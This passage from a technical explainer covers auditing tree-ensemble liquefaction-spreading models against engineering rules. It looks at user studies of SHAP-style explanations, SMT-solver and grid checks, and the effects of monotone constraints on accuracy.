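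When participants were not warned about such signals, they gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. When they were warned, only those who saw explanations based on named concepts rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2. Those who saw maps of the important pixels still gave a median of 3. The study did not test SHAP, but it suggests that knowing what to look for helps only if the explanation shows it in a usable form. In separate tests on medical images and dog photos, pixel maps also highlighted planted signals that the model did not use, so they can raise false alarms too.

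### Six ways to explain a biased loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP plots with other explanations of a biased model. The model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw three scenarios with a man, three with a woman, and one that compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

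In this comparison, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of explanation. A SHAP force plot shows the same values as a waterfall plot in one horizontal bar. ELI5 lists contributions in a coloured table, and Anchors gives if-then rules. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The researchers kept the contributions and feature order the same throughout, so that any differences would come from the display.

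Comprehension questions asked what the model recommended, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each answer. Other questions measured trust and whether participants thought the model was biased. The average scores were:

| Explanation | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
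| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People perceived the most bias with the SHAP force plot, followed by LIME and ELI5. They perceived less bias with the waterfall plot than with the force plot, although both show the same SHAP values. If that difference isn't due to chance, it comes entirely from how the values are displayed.

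Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The researchers' analysis suggests they trusted it less because they perceived more bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust once perceived bias was taken into account. The finding therefore doesn't show that understanding a sound model makes people distrust it.

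The low score for ceteris-paribus profiles matters to auditors because sweeps can reveal violations that SHAP plots do not show. The profiles scored low partly because readers had to estimate each feature's influence from the curves. In a further experiment, the researchers displayed the size and direction of each influence when participants hovered over the plot. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. An auditor who shows sweeps to others should therefore also state the result in numbers, such as how far the output falls.

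Two more experiments tested the effects of the model and its presentation separately. When the researchers replaced the biased model with a fairer one, perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44. When they kept the biased model but used a more complicated display, perceived bias still fell by 0.27 and trust rose by 0.20. Comprehension hardly changed. A display can therefore make a biased model look fairer even to people who can answer questions about it.

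Participants could also perceive bias without detecting a fault. Some thought that even the fairer model discriminated, simply because sex or age was among its inputs. A fault involving sex is easy to suspect, especially in a model with only five features. Every group saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether any of them was better than none. Only 22 of the 818 participants across all the experiments were machine-learning experts, and nobody saw a beeswarm or dependence plot. No participant was asked to check the model against a written domain rule, as an auditor would.

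## Checking the rule on the model directly

An auditor who can run the model can test a domain rule without computing explanations. The tests range from filtering a table of predictions to proving that the rule holds for every input within stated bounds. The more demanding tests can find violations that the simpler ones miss.

### Using the rows that already exist

Filtering the table of predictions is the easiest test. It takes seconds, and any violation it finds is at a real site. But only four training sites meet the condition of rule C, which forbids predicting spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g. Only one meets the condition of rule D, which applies only if the ground is also flat. A model could follow both rules at those sites and still predict spreading almost everywhere else they apply.

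An auditor can use the same rows to test a rule on more cases by overwriting a feature. For rule A, which forbids predictions of spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the auditor can set the groundwater depth to 5.001 m at all 7,291 sites and run the model. This combines deep groundwater with every mix of distance, slope and shaking in the data.

### Sweeps

Rule B requires that stronger shaking never lower the output. Kumar tested it by varying shaking while holding the other three features fixed at each of 120 sampled settings. In the unconstrained XGBoost models, the output fell at some point in all 120 sweeps. The 12 variants of these models had 20 to 100 trees and depths from 3 to 9, so the violations are not due to one choice of model size. In the unconstrained EBMs, the output fell in 116 of the 120 sweeps.

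A single sweep would therefore have revealed the violation without a SHAP plot. The 120 sweeps also show that the violation is widespread, but the count does not measure how far the output fell.

Finding no fall in any sweep would prove much less. If the output fell in 2.5% of all possible sweeps, 120 random sweeps would have about a 5% chance of missing every fall. A sweep can also miss a narrow dip, because the output could fall and recover between two tested levels. Twenty evenly spaced levels between 0.33 and 0.57 g are about 0.013 g apart.

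Such dips are common in tree ensembles. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a small range of one feature in which the output jumps one way and then back. The researchers found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and recovered within a tiny range of a feature measuring how deformed the cells are. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

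For a tree ensemble, the auditor can close these gaps completely. As shaking varies, the output can change only at a split threshold, so it is enough to test one level of shaking between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, one below the lowest and one above the highest. A tree with $L$ leaves has $L - 1$ splits, so Kumar's main model, with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, has 2,280 splits. Even if every split were on shaking, an exact sweep of one site would take 2,281 runs. Sweeping all 7,291 sites would take 16.6 million runs, or about two seconds at the speed of Kumar's grid search.

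### How 1.6 billion points missed a violation

A grid search varies all the features together. Kumar tested rule C on grids with up to 200 evenly spaced values per feature. The largest grid had $200^4$ (1.6 billion) points and took 184 seconds. About 32.6 million of its points met the rule's condition, and none broke the rule. An SMT solver, which searches a logical formula instead of a list of points, found a counterexample in 0.19 seconds.

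The violations lie in a thin strip, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face and on slopes below 0.05%. The grid has 200 distances from 0 to 3.29 km, spaced 16.5 m apart. The nearest ones on either side are 2.496 and 2.513 km, so no grid point falls in the strip. The four coarser grids have no distance in the strip either. The strip covers at most 0.003% of the region where rule C applies, so random sampling would probably miss it too.

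The grid missed the violation because it had no points in the first 5 m or so past the rule's limit, where the model still predicts spreading. An auditor who had added a distance of 2.501 km to the grid could have found the violation with far fewer points. A model's cut-off rarely coincides with the expert's, so it is worth testing just past every threshold in a rule.

The grid check would be a proof if the grid had one point between each pair of neighbouring thresholds for every feature. With 2,280 splits spread over four features, the model has at most about $571^4$ regions, or 106 billion. Checking them all at the same speed would take less than three and a half hours. But the number of regions grows quickly as features are added. The same number of splits spread evenly over ten features could create $4 \times 10^{23}$ regions, too many to check one at a time.

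### Turning the model into a formula

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver takes a formula that combines logic with arithmetic and looks for values that make it true. Kumar used the solver Z3 in four steps:

1. Write each tree as nested if-then-else terms, where $\text{If}(c, a, b)$ equals $a$ when condition $c$ holds and $b$ otherwise.
2. Add up the trees and the model's constant $\beta_0$ to get a formula for the output.
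3. Negate the rule. "Every input obeys the rule" becomes "some input in the box breaks it".
4. Ask the solver for such an input. It returns "sat" with a counterexample, or "unsat", which proves that none exists.

The two-tree toy model from the earlier sections becomes

$$h_1 = \text{If}\bigl(g \ge 2.5,\ \text{If}(p \ge 0.42,\ 0.05,\ -0.1),\ \text{If}(p \ge 0.42,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)\bigr)$$

$$h_2 = \text{If}(\ell \ge 1,\ -0.3,\ 0.2)$$

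where $g$ is groundwater depth, $p$ is shaking and $\ell$ is distance. To check rule A, the solver looks for an input with

$$g > 5 \;\wedge\; h_1 + h_2 > 0$$

If $g$ is above 5, it is also above 2.5, so the first tree can only return −0.1 or 0.05. It returns 0.05 if shaking is at least 0.42 g. The second tree returns 0.2 if the free face is nearer than 1 km. Both conditions can hold at once, and the sum is then +0.25, which is above zero. The solver returns "sat" and gives an input such as groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g.

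Suppose the rule covered only sites at least 1 km from a free face. The second tree would return −0.3, and the highest possible sum would be 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25, so no input could break the rule and the solver would return "unsat".

The solver didn't have to try individual depths such as 5.1 or 5.2 m, because the condition $g > 5$ eliminated half of the first tree at once. In a large ensemble, the hard part is working out which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. For example, the toy trees' highest leaves add up to 0.7, but the first tree's 0.5 requires shallow groundwater, so that sum is irrelevant to rule A. The search always ends, because each tree has finitely many leaves and every condition compares a feature with a number.

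The proof applies to the model only if the formula matches it. Kumar notes that XGBoost stores $\beta_0$ separately from the trees, and leaving it out of the formula would shift every output. XGBoost also rounds numbers to 32 bits, while the solver calculates exactly, so Kumar rounded the thresholds and inputs to 32 bits too.

An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the real model on it, as Kumar did for every one. No single run can confirm an "unsat" result, so an auditor should compare the formula with the model on many inputs, especially near the thresholds, before relying on a proof. Kumar compared the EBM formula with the model on 20 test samples, and the outputs agreed to within $10^{-12}$.

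### What the solver found

The unconstrained XGBoost model broke all four rules, and the solver needed less than a second for each. For rule B, it found the pair described earlier, in which the output falls by 0.15. The other counterexamples are single inputs:

| Rule | Groundwater | Distance | Slope | Shaking | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.001 m | 1.35 km | 1.58% | 0.37 g | +0.065 | 52% |
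| C | 1.73 m | 2.501 km | 0.05% | 0.33 g | +0.169 | 54% |
| D | 1.72 m | 2.501 km | 0.05% | 0.33 g | +0.169 | 54% |

The input that breaks rule C also breaks rule D, because its slope is below 0.1%.

The solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, which need not be the worst, so the violations could be more severe than these three outputs, all barely above zero, suggest. The site in the earlier waterfall plot breaks rule A with an output of +2.31. Kumar also moved the threshold of rule A from 3 to 6 m in half-metre steps, and the model broke the rule every time. The violation of rule A is therefore large and does not depend on setting the threshold at exactly 5 m, whereas the violations of rule C are confined to a strip 5 m wide.

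The unconstrained EBM also broke all four rules, but finding its violation of rule C took 1,331 seconds. Encoding its six two-feature tables for the solver took about 23,400 if-then-else terms alone. A model that an engineer can inspect curve by curve may therefore take longer to check with a solver than a model too complex to read.

### Some inputs, not all

The solver proved that at least one input with groundwater deeper than 5 m violates rule A. Kumar overstates this result by writing that verification proves that any input with groundwater that deep violates the rule. In the toy model, a site with groundwater at 5.5 m and a free face 2 km away satisfies the rule, with an output of −0.25 or −0.4 depending on the shaking. To prove Kumar's claim, the solver would have to show that no input combines $g > 5$ with an output of zero or less.

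To estimate how common violations are, an auditor can draw random inputs that meet the rule's condition and count the positive outputs. With 10,000 inputs, the estimated share is usually within one percentage point of the true share. The estimate depends on how the auditor draws the inputs, and a uniform draw from the box does not reflect how often each kind of site occurs.

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) present XCount, a tool that estimates the number of regions in which a limited change to chosen features can alter the output by more than a set amount. In their small example, a model with two trees has nine regions, two of them affected. The user chooses an error margin $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the estimate is within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true count with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

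Counting is much harder than finding one counterexample. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems on models with 10 to 100 trees, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, and the next best tool solved 721. A count of regions can mislead because regions differ in size. The toy model has four regions where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, and the two nearer than 1 km break rule A. Those two are half of the regions but cover only 30% of the range of distances in the box.

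### Checking monotonicity one tree at a time

The solver needs two copies of the model to check rule B directly. Both copies get the same groundwater, distance and slope, and the solver searches for a case where the copy given stronger shaking has the lower output. It found one quickly in the unconstrained model. Proving that none exists takes longer because the solver has to rule out every combination of leaves. The proof took 480 seconds for a model that Kumar had trained with a monotone constraint.

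Checking the trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. The model's output is the sum of the trees plus a constant, so if no tree's value falls when shaking rises, the output cannot fall. All 100 trees passed, which proves rule B for the whole model.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because one tree can make up for a fall in another. Take two trees that both split on shaking at 0.42 g:

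| Shaking | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 g | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.42 g or more | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The model satisfies the rule even though its first tree violates it. If the second tree split at 0.45 g instead, the sum would drop to 0.3 between 0.42 and 0.45 g, and the model would violate the rule. So when a tree fails, the model still has to be tested with the slower check that uses two copies, or with sweeps.

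The same caution applies to the unconstrained EBM. Kumar counts it as breaking rule B because its shaking curve has 272 falling segments, but the two-feature tables could offset those falls. The sweeps account for these tables because they compare outputs of the whole model.

### Larger models

Kumar's XGBoost model has only four features, and checks on larger models can take far longer. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports that smaller ensembles with shallower trees are easier to verify. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a related problem, deciding whether changing one chosen feature can ever change the predicted class, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

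Testing whether changing a chosen feature can change the sign of the model's output is hard even if every tree has a single split. The proof starts from a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 6, and a target $k$. Each number gets a yes-or-no feature and a tree that returns the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more tree depends on the chosen feature and returns $-k + 0.5$ for "yes" and $-k - 0.5$ for "no". Changing the chosen feature changes the sign of the summed output only if the selected numbers add up to exactly $k$. With $k = 8$, selecting 3 and 5 gives outputs of +0.5 and −0.5. With $k = 10$, no selection works. A fast test for sensitivity would therefore also solve the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard.

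Threshold rules are easier to check on sums of one-split trees, because each feature affects the sum separately and the auditor can pick its worst value without considering the others. A worst-case proof also does not show how long a check takes on a trained model.

The choice of solver greatly affects how long these searches take. Chandra and colleagues compared Z3 with Gurobi, a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These programs represent each split by a variable that is 0 or 1 and use linear inequalities to link the splits to the leaves. On one model with 22 features, they searched for glitches in each feature, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Gurobi finished all 22 searches, in an average of 29 seconds, while Z3 finished none. Glitches involve three inputs, so these searches are harder than checking rule A. Gurobi can also search for the largest violation and, if stopped early, return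 the largest one found so far.

Varshney and colleagues made such programs faster with a shortcut. The two inputs differ only in the chosen features, so if the path to a leaf has no split on those features, either both inputs reach the leaf or neither does. Their tool finished all 1,290 checks on two-class models of up to 800 trees, with a limit of one hour per check. The earlier tool in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) ran out of time on 205 of them. The same shortcut should help with rule B, where only shaking changes.

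### Inputs far from the data

A proof covers only the box the auditor chose. Kumar's box starts at 0.33 g, so an "unsat" result would not cover a site with 0.2 g shaking. Widening the box adds little work for a tree ensemble, because the output stays constant beyond the outermost split.

The solver may also return a counterexample that resembles no real case. Varshney and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises handwritten digits. One counterexample consists of two meaningless blobs, which the model classifies as a 3 and an 8. In a more useful one, both images look like a 3, but the model classifies the second as an 8. Their data-aware method looks for counterexamples of the second kind in two ways:

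- It estimates how common an input is by taking, for each feature, the share of data rows in the same interval between thresholds, and multiplying these shares. The solver then looks for the counterexample with the highest score. Multiplying assumes that the features are independent, so the score is less reliable when they are not.
- It finds boxes that contain no data, each defined by ranges of up to three features, and excludes them from the search.

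The researchers measured how far the counterexamples were from the nearest data point, ignoring the features that were allowed to change. The mean distance was 0.57 for an ordinary search, 0.26 with the score, 0.31 with the excluded boxes and 0.17 with both. Compared with the ordinary search, using both found a counterexample closer to the data in about 86% of comparisons and one farther away in about 12%.

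When the search uses the score, "unsat" still proves the rule for the whole box, because the score only affects which counterexample the solver returns. If boxes are excluded, "unsat" does not rule out violations inside them. For an audit, it is therefore safer to search with the score first, and to exclude empty boxes only if the rule is not meant to cover them.

### When the trees are hidden

All of these solver checks need access to the model's trees. In 2020, Sharma and Wehrheim published a monotonicity test that only requires running the model. They train a decision tree to imitate the model's outputs and use Z3 to find pairs of inputs on which this tree breaks the rule. They then run the real model on those pairs. If the model follows the rule on all of them, they add its outputs to the training data and fit a better tree.

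This method found violations in 68 of 90 models, compared with 58 for random testing with well-spread pairs and 42 for a standard property-based testing tool. It also found violations in two of ten LightGBM models trained to be monotone, which both alternatives missed. However, in nine models, at least one alternative found a violation and this method did not. If Z3 finds no counterexample, that proves the rule only for the imitation tree, whereas Kumar's check proves it for the model itself.

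Some explanations can help such an auditor because they supply a second input. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that the model classifies differently. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a hidden model uses a feature. With random pairs that differ only in that feature, the number is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

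where $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs with different predictions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing them all. For a share of 1% and a 5% chance of missing them, this is about 300 pairs.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual is enough to show which features the model uses and whether it obeys a monotonicity rule. The shortest path to the other class is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes, so each feature changes in proportion to its coefficient. A feature that does not change has a coefficient of zero, so the model does not use it. If the model predicts no spreading at a site and the counterfactual has stronger shaking, the coefficient of shaking is positive and the model obeys rule B.

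This result does not carry over to tree ensembles, where the direction to the nearest decision boundary can differ from one input to another. For single decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path to the leaf as the explanation. On a credit dataset with trees up to 15 levels deep, their auditor needed 54 queries on average, against 905 for random testing.

A counterfactual usually changes several features at once, but rule B compares sites that differ only in shaking. The auditor can instead request a counterfactual in which shaking may only increase and nothing else may change. If the model predicts spreading at the original site and no spreading at the counterfactual, the pair breaks rule B, which the auditor can confirm by running the model on both. This method still misses any fall in the model's output that leaves the predicted class unchanged.

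## Deciding what a violation means and re-checking after a repair

A counterexample proves that the model and the rule disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The cause may be the model, the labels, a missing or badly recorded feature, or the rule itself, and each needs a different repair.

Comparing the rule with the training labels near the counterexample helps narrow down what a violation means. Rule C forbids predicting spreading at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 km from a free face. The labels agree with the rule, since none of the four training sites that meet its condition had spreading. The XGBoost model predicts spreading there anyway, so the model is at fault. Kumar distinguishes such cases from regions with no training data, where the model can only extrapolate.

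The size of the violation matters too. The XGBoost model's violations of rule C all lie within 5 m of the 2.5 km limit, so it would pass if the rule began at 2.51 km. There is no good engineering reason to prefer one limit to the other. Kumar's unconstrained EBM fails more clearly, because it predicts spreading (at 51% probability) on flat ground 2.72 km from a free face.

Rule B, under which stronger shaking must not lower the output, is harder to judge because many of the labels point the other way.

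### Why strongly shaken ground stayed in place

Hsiao and colleagues trace the fault with shaking to the training data, in which 83% of the sites above 0.52 g did not spread. At slightly weaker shaking, the share of sites that spread depends on elevation:

| Shaking | Higher ground | Lower ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 to 0.47 g | 77% (above 3 m) | 44% |
| 0.47 to 0.50 g | 16% (above 4 m) | 58% |

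The share rises with shaking on lower ground, as engineers expect, but drops sharply on higher ground. The researchers explain the two high-ground figures separately. The 16% comes from sites far from the river, and the researchers think that distance is why those sites stayed in place.

The 77% may reflect errors in the labels, which come from comparing images to measure how far the ground moved. The New Zealand Geotechnical Database, which relied on visible cracks, records the same area as having minor liquefaction and no apparent lateral movement. If the cracks are the better guide, many of these positive labels are wrong, and correcting them would remove much of the fall from 77% to 16%. But ground might also shift without cracking visibly, so the image-based labels could still be right. An auditor could remove the disputed sites, retrain the model and check whether its output still falls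 as the shaking input increases.

A badly measured feature shows up differently, as a cluster of errors on the map. In one part of the city, the model recognised only 25% of the test sites that had spread. These misses line up with the Shirley stream, which the distance column leaves out. Adding every stream to the distance calculation might not help, because spreading was rare near Dudley Creek and St. Alban Stream, which are also small.

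The missing stream explains missed cases but doesn't explain the violation of rule B, although the two could be connected. Shaking from a single earthquake varies gradually across a city, so a narrow range of values can identify a neighbourhood. The model may have used values around 0.37 g to identify one.

Soil is another possible explanation. The EBM in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* lowers its predicted risk where groundwater is shallower than 0.7 m, although shallow groundwater should raise the risk. Only 21 training sites have groundwater that shallow, and lateral spreading occurred at 2 of them. If sites were independent and spread at the overall rate of 42%, about one in 700 samples of 21 sites would have 2 or fewer that spread. Neighbouring sites are not independent, but chance alone still seems an unlikely explanation.

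The researchers suspect that soil type, which the model does not include, kept these sites in place. Soil is a weaker explanation for the problem with shaking, because the shaking trend remained when Hsiao and colleagues added soil measurements to their model.

### Other things equal

Rule B compares a site with the same site under stronger shaking. Data from one earthquake never contain this comparison, because each site shook at only one level. The raw data compare different sites, and the result can point the other way even if the rule is true. Suppose 200 sites spread as follows:

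| | Weaker shaking | Stronger shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Low ground near the river | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| High ground far from the river | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All sites | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Stronger shaking goes with more spreading on each kind of ground, but with less spreading across all sites combined, because most of the strongly shaken sites are on high ground. A model with shaking as its only input has to violate rule B to fit these data. A model can fit them and satisfy the rule if its inputs also distinguish the two kinds of ground.

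SHAP values for the second model would correctly show that strong shaking lowers its output, because they describe the model rather than the ground. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this difference in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated customers for whom they know the true effects. Salespeople offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less and are therefore less likely to renew. The model's data has no column for need, so its SHAP values show discounts lowering the predicted chance of renewal, although in the simulation discounts slightly raise the true chance.

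Whether such a pattern needs repair depends on what the model is for. Dillon and colleagues accept it for forecasting revenue, but not for deciding whom to offer a discount. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a medical case from the 1990s in which models trained on pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A model that used it to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients at highest risk.

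Similarly, a model that breaks rule B might be the best tool for filling gaps in a map of the 2011 damage, but it would be a poor one for estimating how a stronger earthquake would affect the same sites.

### Constraining the model

A monotone constraint is a training option that forces the output to move in only one direction as a feature rises. XGBoost enforces it by restricting the splits a tree may make and the values its leaves may take. Kumar constrained groundwater, distance and shaking in one XGBoost model, shaking alone in one EBM, and all four features in another:

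| Model | Test accuracy | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, all four constrained | 67.2% | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |

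The constraints fix the violations of rule B because they impose the same requirement. Rule A limits the output where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, and an output that falls with depth can still exceed that limit. The constrained XGBoost model breaks rule A at a site with groundwater at 5.014 m, a free face 11 m away and shaking of 0.33 g, where it returns +0.221. Since the model obeys rule B, it must also break rule A at that site under any stronger shaking.

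The EBM with four constraints breaks rule A at a site with groundwater at 5.003 m, a free face 3 m away, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. The predicted probability there is 50.3%, which Kumar calls a thin margin, but other counterexamples may have larger margins. If the model's output changes in the required direction with each input throughout the box, its highest output under rule A is at a site with groundwater just over 5 m deep, right at a free face, with the steepest slope and strongest shaking in the box. Running the model on that input would give the largest margin.

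Constraints can also have less effect than they seem to. In *Monotone models*, a user named Garve asked the developers of the EBM software for monotone constraints, and Rich Caruana warned that a model can undo a constraint through a correlated feature. Suppose two columns, $p$ and $q$, both record shaking in g, and the model returns $10p - 30q$. This model satisfies a constraint that the output must not fall as $p$ rises, but when shaking increases by 0.1 g, both columns rise by 0.1 and the output falls by 2. The auditor should therefore write the rule so that both columns change together.

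Elevation is different, because it is a separate physical quantity. A model that obeys rule B may still give high ground a low risk.

InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* recommends correcting a curve after training instead, so that users can see any violation first. The function it provides changes only one curve. If the output must never fall as a feature rises, the documentation advises leaving out every two-feature table that includes that feature. In the discussion that Garve started, the developers make an exception for physical systems where the relationship is certain to be monotone, which seems to cover shaking.

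### Editing the curves by hand

The 2026 EBM study took the second route. The researchers chose the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that made physical sense, fitted smooth one-directional curves to them, and replaced the originals. For distance they drew a step. They then corrected the three tables that pair these features, but only in cells that differed from the new curves by more than 40% of the table's range. On the test set, the results were:

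| | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| Share of predicted spreading that was correct | 82% | 72% |
| False alarms, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Kumar says this editing lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* reports a drop of 4.9 points. Kumar cites the study as a manuscript in preparation, so an earlier version may have had a different result. The share of correct spreading predictions fell by 10 points, which could also explain the discrepancy.

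The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, including 78 new false alarms. One false alarm is site 2639, which is 90 m from the river and shook at 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model got it right, mainly because its table for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. In the edited model, the same table contributes +3.2, and the prediction is wrong. The researchers still prefer the edited model's logic, since strong shaking beside a river should raise the risk. They suspect that something outside the table, such as the soil, held the ground in place.

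### What the accuracy loss does and does not show

The loss from constraints appears on more than one test set. In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the test on ten different parts of the data, Kumar's XGBoost model averaged 83.2% without constraints and 67.4% with them. Across 33 variants, the unconstrained models ranged from 74.0% to 84.2% and the constrained ones from 67.2% to 70.5%.

A model that never predicts spreading would be right at 58% of the sites. XGBoost beats that baseline by about 24 points without constraints and by about 11 with them, so the constraints remove more than half of XGBoost's advantage. The baseline would also obey all four rules, so an auditor should always report accuracy alongside compliance.

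Monotonicity constraints usually lower AUC much less than editing the EBM did. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models on five credit datasets with three boosting programs. The relative loss in AUC ranged from about zero to 2.9%. The edited EBM lost 9% by the same measure, although editing a finished model is not the same as retraining it.

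Part of the difference comes from how Koklev chose the constraints, checking each direction against the training data and leaving features with mixed evidence unconstrained. Shaking in Christchurch would probably have failed that check. Kumar's EBMs lost 9.6 points when only shaking was constrained, and 12.9 when the other three features were constrained too. Most of the loss therefore came with the shaking constraint, which conflicts with the labels.

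The loss shows how useful the forbidden pattern was for predicting labels from this one earthquake, which also supplied the test sites. None of this is evidence that stronger shaking makes ground safer. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the asthma pattern likewise raises test accuracy, and advises keeping such features in the model during training and editing their effects afterwards.

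The loss of accuracy doesn't show that the constrained models are better, either. The case for rule B comes from soil dynamics, and both Kumar and the EBM study tested their models only on Christchurch sites. Data from an earthquake that shook different parts of the region hardest would show whether the repaired models predict better in that case. A large loss is also a reason to look for missing features. If a new column explains why the strongly shaken sites stayed in place, a constrained model that includes it should recover some of the lost accuracy.

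### Testing every rule again

After a model is constrained on shaking, its plots for shaking can look right even though it still breaks other rules. Because the constrained XGBoost model obeys rule B, raising the shaking at a site can never lower the site's interventional SHAP value for shaking. An auditor who found the original fault in a dependence plot and rechecked only that plot could conclude that the model was fixed, although it still breaks three of the four rules.

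The same caution applies to the edited EBM, even for rule B. In its beeswarm plot, SHAP values for shaking now rise with shaking. But the researchers did not edit the table that pairs shaking with elevation, which had the largest average influence in the original model. If the values in that table fall more steeply with shaking than the other terms rise, the model's output will still fall as shaking increases at some sites. Sweeps of the whole model would test for this.

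A repair can also make the model violate a rule it previously satisfied. At site 2639, editing one table raised the output by 6.9 in log-odds, enough to take a probability from 1% to 91%. A similar increase at a riverside site with deep groundwater could create a new violation of rule A.

Rerunning the old counterexamples is quick but not sufficient, because a retrained model may fail elsewhere. For rule A, the solver found a counterexample 1.35 km from a free face in the unconstrained XGBoost model and another 11 m from a free face in the constrained model. The auditor therefore has to repeat the full search for every rule.

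Kumar suggests but does not test a more direct repair for threshold and compound rules. Wherever a site meets a rule's condition, the program replaces any positive output with zero. Adding these caps for rules A and C to the constrained XGBoost model would make it obey all four rules, since any model that obeys C also obeys D.

These caps would not break rule B. The cap for rule A applies at every level of shaking, and an output that never falls as shaking increases still never falls after the program caps it at zero. The cap for rule C lowers outputs only below 0.35 g, so it can only make the rise from weak to strong shaking larger. A cap that applied only above some level of shaking could break rule B, because the output might drop where the cap begins.

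Few Christchurch sites meet either condition, so the caps would reduce accuracy only slightly. They would also not change how the model uses groundwater at depths of up to 5 m. A site at 4.99 m could still get a high probability of spreading, while the same site at 5.01 m would get at most 50%.
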